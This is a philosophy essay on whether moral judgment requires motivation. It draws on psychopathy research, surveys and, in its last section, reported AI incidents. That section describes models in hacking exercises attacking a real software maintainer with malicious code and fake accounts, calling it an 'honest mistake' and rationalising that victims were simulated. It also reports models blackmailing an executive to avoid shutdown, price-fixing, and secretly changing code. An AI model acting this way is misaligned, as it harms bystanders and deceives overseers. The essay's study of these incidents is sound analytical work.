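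Björnsson and Francén Olinder argue in *Internalists Beware* that even community internalism is too strong as a claim about the concept of moral judgment. They used to share the intuition that amoralists make no moral judgments, but changed their minds after considering the "cynical hypothesis" that nobody has ever been moved by morality itself. According to this hypothesis, we evolved a dislike of other people's wrongdoing, and so a desire not to look like wrongdoers ourselves. Since we deceive others best if we also deceive ourselves, we sincerely believe that we act for moral reasons.

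They illustrate the idea with experiments by Daniel Batson and colleagues, who asked people to divide a rewarding task and a boring one between themselves and another participant. Those who wanted to be fair could toss a coin in private. Of the people who said they had tossed it, 90% gave themselves the rewarding task, as did 90% of those who hadn't. When Batson's team put people in front of a mirror, the figure for those who tossed the coin fell to 50%.

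Björnsson and Francén Olinder think the cynical hypothesis is probably false. But they argue that if it turned out to be true, we would conclude that moral opinions motivate people less directly than we had supposed, not that nobody had ever thought anything was wrong. So the concept of a moral opinion doesn't require anyone in the community to be morally motivated.

They explain our reaction to Lenman's planet by comparing it with Saul Kripke's tiger example. If explorers found animals in a remote jungle that looked like tigers but were reptiles, we would say that they weren't tigers. But if all the animals we have ever called tigers turned out to be reptiles, we would say that tigers are reptiles. The first reaction shows only that we compare the new animals with what we believe tigers are like, not that the concept of a tiger excludes reptiles. Similarly, we deny that the people of Amorality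 have moral opinions because we compare them with ourselves, and we assume that we have moral motivation.

This explanation applies equally to the unmoved AI, and it weakens any argument that rests on the AI's seeming too alien to make moral judgments. But the people in the cynical hypothesis aren't completely unmoved, since their moral opinions still affect what they do through their wish to look good. Björnsson and Francén Olinder accept that some link of that kind might be part of the concept. They also leave open the possibility that moral motivation is part of what moral opinions are, as being H2O is part of what water is. If so, the AI's verdicts might only look like moral opinions, much like the reptiles in the jungle. To find out, we would need a good theory of human moral psychology as well as intuitions about imaginary planets.

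Ridge (2019), in *Internalists Relax*, uses blame to defend internalism against the cynical hypothesis. He draws on Stephen Darwall's view that it makes no sense to blame someone for an act while admitting that she had no decisive reason to avoid it. If the AI judges that it would be to blame for stripping the hospital, it is therefore committed to thinking that it has decisive reason not to. Ridge argues that the AI is irrational if it considers the question and is still unmoved, and less than fully rational if it spares the hospital for a different reason that it thinks much weaker, such as good publicity.

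If Ridge is right, the unmoved AI is irrational, but it can still make moral judgments. It could avoid the charge of irrationality by saying that stripping the hospital is wrong but that nobody should blame the AI for it, any more than people blame a flood. Ridge mentions the idea that it would be unfair to blame someone who could not have been motivated to act differently, and the AI might say that it could not have been. However, he finds it plausible that judging an act wrong just is judging that someone who did it without an excuse would be to blame. In that case the AI would have to say that its fixed goal is an excuse.

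### What makes "wrong" mean wrong?

Lenman challenged externalists to say what "good" means without mentioning motivation. Many realists reply that a word can refer to something even if nobody can define the word. People talked about water long before they knew that it was H2O. According to the causal theory of reference, their word referred to H2O because H2O filled their rivers and cups and so regulated how they used the word. Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, lists Brink among the realists who apply this theory to moral words. On their view, "wrong" refers to whatever property has regulated our use of the word over the centuries, and we may still have a lot to learn about that property.

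A speaker can also borrow a word's reference from other people. A woman who can't tell platinum from white gold can still wonder whether her ring is platinum, because she uses the word for the metal that jewellers call platinum. An AI that learned "wrong" from human writing could refer to wrongness in the same way, regardless of what it wanted. Its 60 disagreements with us would be compatible with this too, because people can all be mistaken about a particular action, just as jewellers can about a particular ring.

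Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, uses a theory of this general kind to reconcile the two sides. She argues that the world, not expert opinion, determines how we ought to apply our concepts, and that we can think with concepts we only partly grasp. A child who wrongly believes that all penguins live in cold places still has beliefs about penguins. Sawyer suggests that anyone who fully grasped a moral concept would be motivated by it, but that an amoralist who only partly grasps the concept can still use it to make real moral judgments.

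Her example, from Mark Greenberg, is Alice, a libertarian philosopher who persuades herself that fairness is only equality in disguise and that equality has no value. She can still tell which procedures are fair, but fairness no longer moves her. It would be implausible to say that she now means only "what other people call fair", because she has changed her mind about whether fairness matters, not about which procedures are fair. The example is persuasive, but Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, point out that this kind of indifference is easiest to accept with relatively specific moral words such as "justice". It is harder to imagine someone unmoved by what she thinks she ought to do, all things considered.

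The unmoved AI is a difficult case for Sawyer. She says people grasp a concept better the more they know about the things it applies to, and the AI knows more than anyone about wrong actions. Alice is unmoved because she has a mistaken theory, much as Albert misunderstands sofas, but the AI has made no such mistake. Sawyer would have to say either that the AI would be moved, or that it has a gap in its knowledge of wrongness that never shows up in its verdicts or explanations.

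The best-known test of the causal theory is a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. It adapts an example of Hilary Putnam's, in which a planet otherwise just like ours has a different liquid, XYZ, in its rivers. The inhabitants use "water" to mean XYZ, so we don't disagree with them when we say that water is H2O and they say it isn't. Now suppose that the total amount of happiness regulates our use of moral words, while respect for persons regulates theirs. We say it is right to push a man off a bridge if his body will stop a runaway trolley and save five people, and they say it is wrong. The causal theory implies that we are talking about different things, as with water, and so don't disagree, but it seems obvious that we do.

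Sinhababu describes several replies from defenders of such theories. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell suggest that the two sides disagree about how to use moral words. David Merli and David Copp suggest that the two sides disagree about what to do, which need not be a moral disagreement. Janice Dowell argues that ordinary speakers are poor judges of whether people who speak an imaginary language mean the same as they do.

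Sinhababu avoids all these replies with a story about one person. You wake up on an alien planet after a spaceship crash, and a nurse asks you about the man on the bridge. You say it would be wrong to push him. The nurse then explains that there are two Earths, and that happiness regulates moral words on one and respect for persons regulates them on the other. You come from the first, and your answer is the result of brain damage. If the question had been about water, you would accept the correction, but most of us would not conclude that it must be right to push the man. Sinhababu also imagines we discover that racism and sexism have been the strongest influences on our moral words throughout history. The causal theory would then imply that racism and sexism are right, and he takes this to show that the theory is false.

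We could put the nurse's question to an AI. Suppose it had concluded that pushing the man was wrong, and its engineers then told it that all the moral writing it had learned from came from the Earth where happiness regulates moral words. If it changed its verdict at once, it would be using "wrong" to refer to whatever people on that Earth use the word to refer to. If it replied that those people were mistaken about ethics, it would be treating the question as we do, but it could still not care about the man on the bridge.

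Moral Twin Earth therefore counts against one account of how the AI could mean what we mean, but it doesn't show that the AI means something else. Tresan points out that such thought experiments test whether having the right attitudes is enough to make a belief moral, whatever the belief is about. We think the people of Twin Earth are talking about morality largely because they care about what they call right. The unmoved AI raises the separate question of whether a belief can be moral without those attitudes.

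In *'Good' On Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord (1997) offers realists an alternative to the simple causal theory. He agrees that moral words refer to kinds of things that regulate our use of them, but he thinks these are moral kinds rather than natural ones. Chemists can tell us what unites all samples of water, but we need moral theory to work out what unites all wrong actions. Two speakers mean the same by "wrong" if the same moral kind regulates their use of it, even if the acts that influenced them have little in common scientifically. People on the two Earths can therefore disagree.

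On this account, the AI's word "wrong" refers to wrongness if the AI's use of it responds to actions that are in fact wrong, and if the AI uses it for whatever morally significant kind those actions belong to. The AI meets the first condition because it sorts actions correctly. It could meet the second by treating its verdicts as answers to a moral question and revising them whenever it found a better moral theory. Neither condition requires it to want anything. Lenman would no doubt ask to whom these kinds are significant, since wrongness makes no difference to what the AI does. An externalist can answer that wrongness is significant for what everyone ought to do, including the AI, and that the AI knows this as well as we do.

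## What the human cases show

Brink's argument requires only that we can imagine an amoralist, but internalists would find a real one much harder to dismiss. Researchers have looked for real cases mainly among psychopaths and people with damage to one area at the front of the brain. A person would be a counterexample to unconditional internalism only if they understood what "wrong" means, sincerely judged an act wrong, and had no motivation at all to avoid it.

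Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare (not to be confused with R. M. Hare) that scores people on traits such as superficial charm, habitual lying, impulsiveness, and a lack of empathy and remorse. Psychopathy comes in degrees, so researchers must choose a cut-off score. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong says psychopaths make up less than 1% of the population but a disproportionately large share of prisoners. They can usually tell an interviewer that murder and assault are wrong, which makes them look like amoralists. But they are known for lying, whereas Svavarsdóttir could stipulate that Patrick was honest.

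### Hitting the waiter and wearing pyjamas

Most people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. A restaurant can make it all right for customers to wear pyjamas by allowing it, but it can't make it all right to hit the waiter. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in psychiatric hospitals and found that the psychopaths treated the two kinds of rule much more alike.

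Many philosophers took this to show that psychopaths don't understand morality. If they are right, psychopaths don't support Brink's argument, because a man who thinks hitting a waiter is wrong only in the way that wearing pyjamas is wrong hasn't grasped what wrongness is. But Blair's psychopaths made the opposite mistake. They classed too many rules as moral and judged wearing pyjamas to be as bad as violence, as Levy (2014) observes in *Psychopaths and blame*. Patients who hoped for release had an obvious reason to condemn everything.

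Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, raise two further doubts. The scenarios were written for children, and nobody knows how adult psychopaths would do on adult ones. Young people with psychopathic tendencies err by judging most acts permissible, while adult psychopaths err by being too strict, and it is unclear why the same lack of emotion would lead to opposite errors.

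In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) changed the task so that prisoners could not do well by condemning everything. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that exactly half were morally wrong, and asked them to sort the list. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how accurately he sorted the acts. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong, which is a weaker claim than saying that they do know.

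Levy thinks the new task was too easy. Telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each group gave them a clue, and intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers. He suggests that intelligent prisoners could pick up the pattern in how other people use moral words. Prisoners with high scores on the emotional part of the checklist still did worse, perhaps because they had to fall back on their own judgment when the clues weren't enough.

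This is a small-scale version of Hare's account of the unmoved AI, in which someone sorts actions correctly by attending to how other people talk. The test can't show whether the prisoners were doing this, because the experimenters scored them against the ordinary classification. A prisoner who judged for himself would get the same score as one who reported public opinion. To tell them apart, we would need cases in which the public is mistaken and the prisoner is right, like the 60 disagreements between the AI and everyone else, and no study of psychopaths includes such cases.

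### "Simply don't care"

The best-known evidence for Brink comes from Cima and colleagues. They studied 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and 35 men with no criminal record. Each man read 21 dilemmas, including whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, and answered yes or no to "Would you do it?"

All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance, for example by pulling a switch, than with their own hands, and the groups did not differ significantly. The men also completed a questionnaire on matters such as the importance of keeping promises and not stealing. Psychopaths scored 276 on average, other offenders 290 and the comparison group 286, again with no significant differences. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know what is right or wrong "but simply don't care". Researchers still quote this conclusion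 as an established finding, for example in *When empathy leads to aggression* (2025).

The study does not support so strong a claim. It included only 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a real difference. In 4 of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others, psychopaths were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to say they would cause the harm, though answers varied so much that this may have been chance. A more serious problem is that "Would you do it?" is a question about what someone would do, not about right and wrong. A man might think that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong and still truthfully say he would do it.

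The study did not measure whether the men cared, either. The researchers inferred that the psychopaths didn't care from their crimes and their flat emotions. (In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths.) But a man who robs a shop may have been slightly reluctant, which is all that unconditional internalism requires. Nobody has given psychopaths a test like Eggers's two buttons, which would reveal even the faintest moral motivation.

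Tassy and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students two questions that Cima's team had not separated: whether they would do what each dilemma described, and whether it was acceptable to do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person for several, but did not differ in what they judged acceptable. This is closer to what Brink would predict, since the judgments stay the same while their influence on choice weakens. But these students only scored somewhat higher than their classmates, and their judgments still had some influence on their choices.

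Larger bodies of evidence support the same conclusion. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas like the footbridge and 0.10 with less advanced moral reasoning, so it accounted for about 2.6% of the variation in the dilemma answers and 1% of the variation in reasoning. We would expect much stronger correlations if psychopaths couldn't tell right from wrong.

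It is less clear that these tests measure moral understanding. In the dilemmas, an "unusual" answer is to kill one person to save several, which many utilitarians think is correct. The tests of reasoning are based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development and include cases such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Answers that appeal to universal principles score higher than answers about staying out of prison. For *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (2017), Marshall, Watts and colleagues gave such a test to 191 undergraduates. Selfish and manipulative traits correlated at −0.29 with the score for principled reasoning, while most other psychopathic traits had little or no connection with it. A 1977 study found that psychopaths reasoned at a higher level than other people.

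*Rational, emotional, or both?* suggests that different psychopathic traits may also have opposite effects on people's choices. If so, an overall psychopathy score would hide both effects. A weak correlation with that score therefore doesn't show that every psychopath's moral understanding is normal.

### Gaps in understanding

Some psychopaths may be indifferent to harm because they don't think it is very wrong. The 2016 meta-analysis describes several studies in which people with psychopathic traits rated harm and unfairness as less relevant to morality than other people did. Such a person is not ignoring his moral judgment when he hurts someone, so his case is not evidence for or against the claim that people can ignore their moral judgments.

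*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports a more specific gap in samples of the general public, where psychopathy affected people's judgments about frightening others. The researchers suspect that the usual dilemmas miss this because they test abstract principles, which people can apply by reasoning about words. Someone who has never felt much fear may not see what is so bad about a threat, even if he can recite the rule against making one. The unmoved AI has no such gap, since we have supposed that it judges threats correctly too.

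In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) warn that when someone would push the man off the footbridge, the usual dilemmas can't show whether that person cares more than most about the five people on the track or just cares less about killing. They also describe research that bears directly on inverted-commas judgment, in which people with high and low psychopathy scores were asked what they found acceptable and what they thought society would. Those with high scores seemed both to know less about society's standards and to give them less weight.

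If a psychopath's own verdicts differ from the ones he attributes to society, his own verdicts are not just reports of what society thinks. That is evidence against Hare's account of them. But Hare could answer that "I find it acceptable" may express only what the man is willing to tolerate, in which case it isn't a moral judgment.

### Reacting to the word "murder"

Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the 2012 study with Aharoni and Kiehl, now thinks that psychopaths do not make moral judgments in the same sense as other people. His evidence is a test based on research into unconscious racial bias. The experimenters show people a word such as "murder" just before they respond to something else. In most people, the word makes a negative response more likely, and the effect occurs in less than a second, too quickly for anyone to control or easily fake.

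Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators gave the test to prisoners. Those with low psychopathy scores showed the usual effect. In those with high scores, words for moral wrongs had a much weaker effect or none, although words for unpleasant things unrelated to morality had the normal effect. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, and that their moral talk is "in inverted commas". He thinks courts should treat psychopaths like legally insane defendants and confine them securely instead of punishing them.

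The test improves on interviews because it doesn't rely on what psychopaths say about themselves. But it detects a quick negative reaction, and Brink never claimed that amoralists have one. He would say that the prisoners believe murder is wrong but lack the feeling that usually goes with the belief. To infer that they don't judge murder to be wrong, Sinnott-Armstrong has to assume that a moral judgment requires the reaction, which is close to the point in dispute.

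Sinnott-Armstrong also uses "inverted commas" more loosely than Hare did. He means that psychopaths use moral language to manipulate people or to fit in, whereas Hare meant that a speaker is reporting other people's standards. A person can use moral language to manipulate or fit in without reporting other people's standards, just as a salesman may mention a car's new brakes only because he wants to sell it and still believe that it has new brakes.

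### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is an area low in the front of the brain that helps connect emotions with decisions. Injuries there can leave people with normal intelligence but little concern for others or their own future, a condition that neurologists have called "acquired sociopathy". The most famous patient was Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an explosion that drove an iron rod through his head in 1848.

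In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that such patients make moral judgments without the corresponding motivation, which makes them real counterexamples to unconditional internalism. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) sets out the evidence. Unlike lifelong psychopaths, these patients grew up with ordinary emotions, and they typically do well on Kohlberg's tests, so they seem to have mastered moral concepts. But when experimenters show them morally disturbing material, their skin conductance (a measure of sweating) hardly changes, and they report feeling little.

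The evidence that they are unmoved is indirect. Sweating is a sign of arousal, and people can want to do something without being aroused by it. An experienced nurse may calmly want to help a patient whose wounds would make a visitor sweat.

Michael Cholbi challenged the other half of Roskies's case. We usually work out what people believe from what they do as well as what they say. If a patient says that lying is wrong but nothing he does fits with his believing it, Cholbi argues, we need a reason to trust his words over his behaviour. This is a fair demand, but Roskies can partly meet it. The patient presumably believed that lying was wrong before his injury, and he remembers the rest of what he knew. It would be surprising if damage to an area concerned with emotion had removed this belief but not his beliefs about geography. Noncognitivists would not be surprised, but they can't use this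 as a reply to Roskies unless they have already argued for noncognitivism.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine object that the tests measure the wrong kind of judgment. Internalism is mainly about a person's judgment that she herself ought to do something here and now, whereas Kohlberg's questions are about what a man in a story should do about his dying wife. A patient might answer such questions well and still fail to judge, when he is about to deceive his employer, that he ought not to. He would then not be acting against his moral judgment, since he made none at the time. The objection has some force against evidence from questionnaires, but it would not apply to the unmoved AI, which says that stripping the hospital would be wrong while it is planning to do so.

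The patients' judgments are not entirely normal either. Cima and colleagues cite work by Michael Koenigs and others in which these patients agreed with most people about most dilemmas, but were more willing to approve of directly harming one person for the sake of several. This difference appeared only in a narrow group of cases and need not be a mistake, but it makes it harder to claim that the injury removed motivation and left moral judgment untouched.

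Even if Roskies is right about the patients, they are counterexamples only to unconditional internalism. A conditional internalist can say that someone with this kind of brain damage is not psychologically normal, or not practically rational, so the claim never applied to them. Community internalists can point out that the patients used to care and live among people who still do. Smith's comparison with colour also allows for the patients, as it does for the man who went blind at forty and the AI that cared for a year before its engineers replaced its goal.

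### Students who agree with Peter Singer

Healthy people can also seem unmoved by a moral judgment. In *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, Sackris (2021) reports that many of his students accept Peter Singer's conclusion that people in rich countries ought to give up small luxuries to save lives abroad. They could donate from their phones as soon as class ended, but when he asks at the next class whether anyone has given up a daily latte for famine relief, nobody has.

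Sackris considers three things an internalist might say about the students. First, they may be practically irrational, as Smith's account implies if they have no motivation to give. Sackris thinks this is too harsh on most people who study ethics. Second, they may not have made real moral judgments, but few teachers would say that about the same students' views on torture, which they have equally little chance to act on in class. Third, they may have been motivated too weakly to do anything. He thinks nobody can rule this out, because others can observe only whether the students act. He quotes Elinor Mason's complaint that internalists who fall back on some motivation, "however slight and ineffective", need an independent argument for it.

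The students are not amoralists, since nearly all of them would wade into a pond to save a drowning child. Sackris suggests that "moral judgment" may cover several states of mind, some that motivate people and some that don't. If he is right, one person could have both kinds, and the unmoved AI might have only the kind his students have about famine relief. An externalist could accept this, because Brink needs only some real moral judgments that fail to motivate people.

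### What ordinary people say

If internalism is a claim about the concept of a moral judgment, the way people use that concept should count as some evidence about it. In 2002 the philosopher Shaun Nichols asked undergraduates about a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Most said the man really did understand that it was wrong. Nichols took this as evidence that the ordinary concept is not internalist.

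Gunnar Björnsson and colleagues repeated the survey and published quite different results in 2015. They also thought its question was a poor one, because saying that a man "understands that it is wrong" may mean only that he knows how others regard the act, as Hare thought. When they asked instead whether an unmotivated person believed that an act was wrong, people were less willing to say yes, and a majority seemed to have an internalist idea of moral belief. Björnsson's work with Francén Olinder shows that he does not think such reactions reveal what the concept of moral belief requires.

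Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri offered a way to reconcile these results. They distinguished "thin" belief, which is storing information and treating it as true, from "thick" belief, which also involves some emotional commitment or readiness to act. In their experiments, people were willing to say that someone with no moral motivation knew an act was wrong and believed it in the thin sense, but not that he believed it in the thick sense. Buckwalter and Turri concluded that internalists and externalists may be talking about different kinds of belief.

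On this view, the unmoved AI believes thinly, but not thickly, that stripping the hospital is wrong. This would explain why philosophers given the same facts divide so evenly. But the view favours Brink slightly more than it seems to, because a thin belief that an act is wrong is still a belief about wrongness, not about public opinion, and having one presumably requires the concept of wrongness. Hare and Smith would each have to deny that the AI has even the thin belief.

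All these surveys were about human beings. In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) asked people about AI in nine studies with 3,895 participants. People who thought an AI was more intelligent also tended to think it was more moral. They expected it to be better at telling right from wrong and more motivated to do what is right. These expectations affected how far they trusted it and how dangerous they thought it was. Myers and Everett appeal to the orthogonality thesis and regard the inference from intelligence to morality as a mistake.

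The result is compatible with both internalism and externalism. People seem to expect moral knowledge and moral motivation to come together, but externalists expect the same of human beings because, as Brink argues, nearly everyone has some sympathy. People may be extending to machines a rule that works fairly well for humans, without treating motivation as part of the concept of moral knowledge. Similarly, someone can infer from a man's height that he is heavy without thinking that being heavy is part of the concept of being tall.

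The habit is a good reason to be careful with surveys about the unmoved AI. People who read that a machine can tell right from wrong may assume, without noticing, that it is at least a little reluctant to do wrong. If they then say it makes moral judgments, they may be thinking of a different machine from the one the survey describes. Even a perfect survey could establish only what people would call the paperclip maker's state of mind, and someone would have to examine the machine to find out whether its verdict on the hospital affects its plans.

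## What current AI systems show

Large language models such as Claude and GPT are programs trained first to predict human writing and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. None of them has a single goal like the paperclip maker's, but they discuss ethics fluently and work alone for hours at a time, so researchers can compare their moral judgments with their conduct. Unlike psychologists studying prisoners, researchers can also return a model to the same point in a task a hundred times, change one fact, and either let it continue or stop it to ask a question.

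### An attack on a bystander

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave hacking exercises to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had access to the real internet, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of its 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

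In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to reach the data by permitted means and targeted a software project whose maintainer was unconnected with the exercise. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When reviewers objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and tried to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Nobody approved the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

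The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether such a belief explained the attack. When a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the model continues from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then gave the model each edited summary and either let it resume its task, in a simulation where it could do no damage, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

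After about four additions of facts about the victim, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even after all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. If Mythos 5 had any motive for leaving the maintainer alone, it seems to have been closer to obedience than to concern for the maintainer.

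This looks a lot like the unmoved AI, since the model's answers changed with the evidence but its conduct did not. However, the questions were about harm and the limits of the exercise. An agent can agree that an act will harm a stranger without judging the act wrong, so the answers do not amount to a moral judgment.

The answers also came from separate runs, so they are open to an objection that Kennett and Fine raised against the studies of brain-damaged patients. They argued that a correct answer to a question need not be the agent's judgment at the moment of acting. Among the runs in which models attacked, between 11% and 57% contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm, depending on the model. In the rest, the model may have made no moral judgment to ignore. People keep their beliefs while thinking about something else, but it is less obvious that a language model keeps its beliefs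 from one run to the next.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which seemed to suspect it was in a test. But when Järviniemi and colleagues instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and conduct in just three models, all Anthropic's.

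### Making excuses

Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to think that its victim did not exist. Svavarsdóttir's Patrick, by contrast, accepts that the persecuted stranger is real, and the unmoved AI likewise accepts the facts about the ventilators.

AISI's researchers listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model in the study, including less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability does not explain them. This result does not fit the expectation, held by people in Myers and Everett's surveys, that a more intelligent AI would be more moral.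 The researchers at AISI call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task.

In September 2026, Anthropic analysed a separate incident and found the same pattern. Mythos 5 was again doing a hacking exercise. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

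When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from this run, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet. One of these occasions came at action 81 of nearly 1,900, when the model noticed that the library seemed real. At the next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real library would be an attack and not okay. This judgment, made in the middle of the task, is much closer to a moral verdict than anything in AISI's questions. The model then changed its mind about the facts and decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. On that view the verdict no longer applied, so the model did not act in open defiance of it.

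Anthropic's researchers also went back to many points in the run and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. That figure fell to about 15% some 180 actions later and was near zero by the time the model published the package. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back what it was doing in only 7%. One copy had put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged, it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

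If the model had been wholly indifferent to harming people, it would have had no obvious reason to lower the figure. The excuses suggest that the thought of a real victim had some tendency to stop it, and in a person we would take them as a sign of conscience.

But two explanations of the excuses do not require the model to have a conscience. The first is that the model wrote them for its readers. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. An AI that did not care about right and wrong would also make excuses to people who could switch it off. The second is that training encouraged the excuses. If training rewards models for finishing tasks, it may also encourage the reasoning that tends to come before a finished task, including reasoning that concludes the model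 may continue. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training and could not find a single one.

Other experiments show more directly that Mythos 5 was not completely indifferent. The researchers first edited the run to make it clearer that the internet was real. Just before committing to the plan, the model then said that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still took the unauthorised step about 45% of the time. The researchers next added a line stating explicitly that the machine the model was contacting was live on the public internet. After that, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, and in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it instead, which the paperclip maker would have had no reason to do.

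This result is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding that 16 facts about the maintainer made no difference. One possible reason is that Anthropic's line came immediately before the model's next action, whereas AISI's facts were in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic found that the model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which targets were in scope came directly before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Similarly, XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks on the maintainer less likely, but that an attack almost never stopped once it had begun.

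Someone whose good intentions last only as long as the latest reminder is weak-willed, not an amoralist. A man who has decided to give up drinking may put down his glass when his wife looks at him and pick it up again ten minutes later. Mythos 5 fits this description imperfectly, because a weak-willed person typically still believes that he ought not to do what he is doing, and Mythos 5 often talked itself out of that belief. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in another of Anthropic's incidents, recognised that the company was real but assumed, without checking, that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its conduct followed its judgement of what was allowed.

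### Blackmail and price-fixing

In 2025, Anthropic reported experiments on "agentic misalignment" in which a model condemned an act and performed it in the same run. In the best known experiment, a model manages email for a fictional company and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to save itself, and tested 16 models from several companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

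Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, and then sent the threat. They did not argue that the executive was imaginary or that blackmail was permissible in the circumstances. This appears to be the case Brink says is possible, in which an agent states a moral verdict, does not retract it, and acts against it.

When a model writes "this is unethical, but I will be shut down," that is weak evidence of complete indifference, because the model may have cared somewhat about the ethics but cared more about something else. The scenario can't show how much weight the moral consideration had, because it was set against both the model's survival and the goal in its instructions. Unconditional internalism requires only that a moral judgment bring some motivation, even if other motives always outweigh it.

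In another version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This is the opposite of the pattern in the hacking exercises, where Mythos 5 treated the idea of a simulation as permission to attack. A model might think that a simulated hacking exercise is meant for hacking and that a simulated temptation is meant to test restraint. If so, both models were acting on what they thought the exercise was for.

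A follow-up report from Anthropic describes four more kinds of misconduct in simulations: secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling records to influence later decisions, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. Such cases support Brink's description only if the model also judged its conduct to be wrong. Claude Fable 5 comes closer to fitting that description, because in a business simulation mentioned by Anthropic it took part in price-fixing after describing the practice as unethical. But it too rationalised what it was doing, which Patrick never does.

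### Inside the model

Sinnott-Armstrong tried to look beyond what psychopaths say by measuring their quick reactions to words. Researchers can examine the inside of a language model much more directly, because they can read and alter all of its activations, the numbers it computes.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for traces of five moral concerns that some psychologists think underlie human morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied 14 models of between 7 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. To find the trace of care, for example, they gave a model short scenarios about that concern, and others about the remaining concerns or about breaches of mere convention. Each scenario produces a list of activations, and the researchers subtracted one average from the other:

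v = average(care scenarios) − average(contrast scenarios)

The result, v, is a direction in the model's activation space. To test it, Yu and colleagues ran the model on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without showing it the labels, and measured how far each post's activations pointed along v. The posts separated along v in a way that matched the human labels. The researchers then added multiples of v to the activations while the model was answering moral questions, which shifted its answers in predictable ways. The direction therefore helps produce the model's verdicts.

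This is good evidence against comparing current models to the child with the kitchen clock, who had no idea what an hour is. The models have and use an organised set of moral distinctions. But the changes Yu and colleagues produced were in the models' moral answers. Brink and Hare both expect an amoralist to have something inside her that produces correct verdicts, so finding it does not decide between their views.

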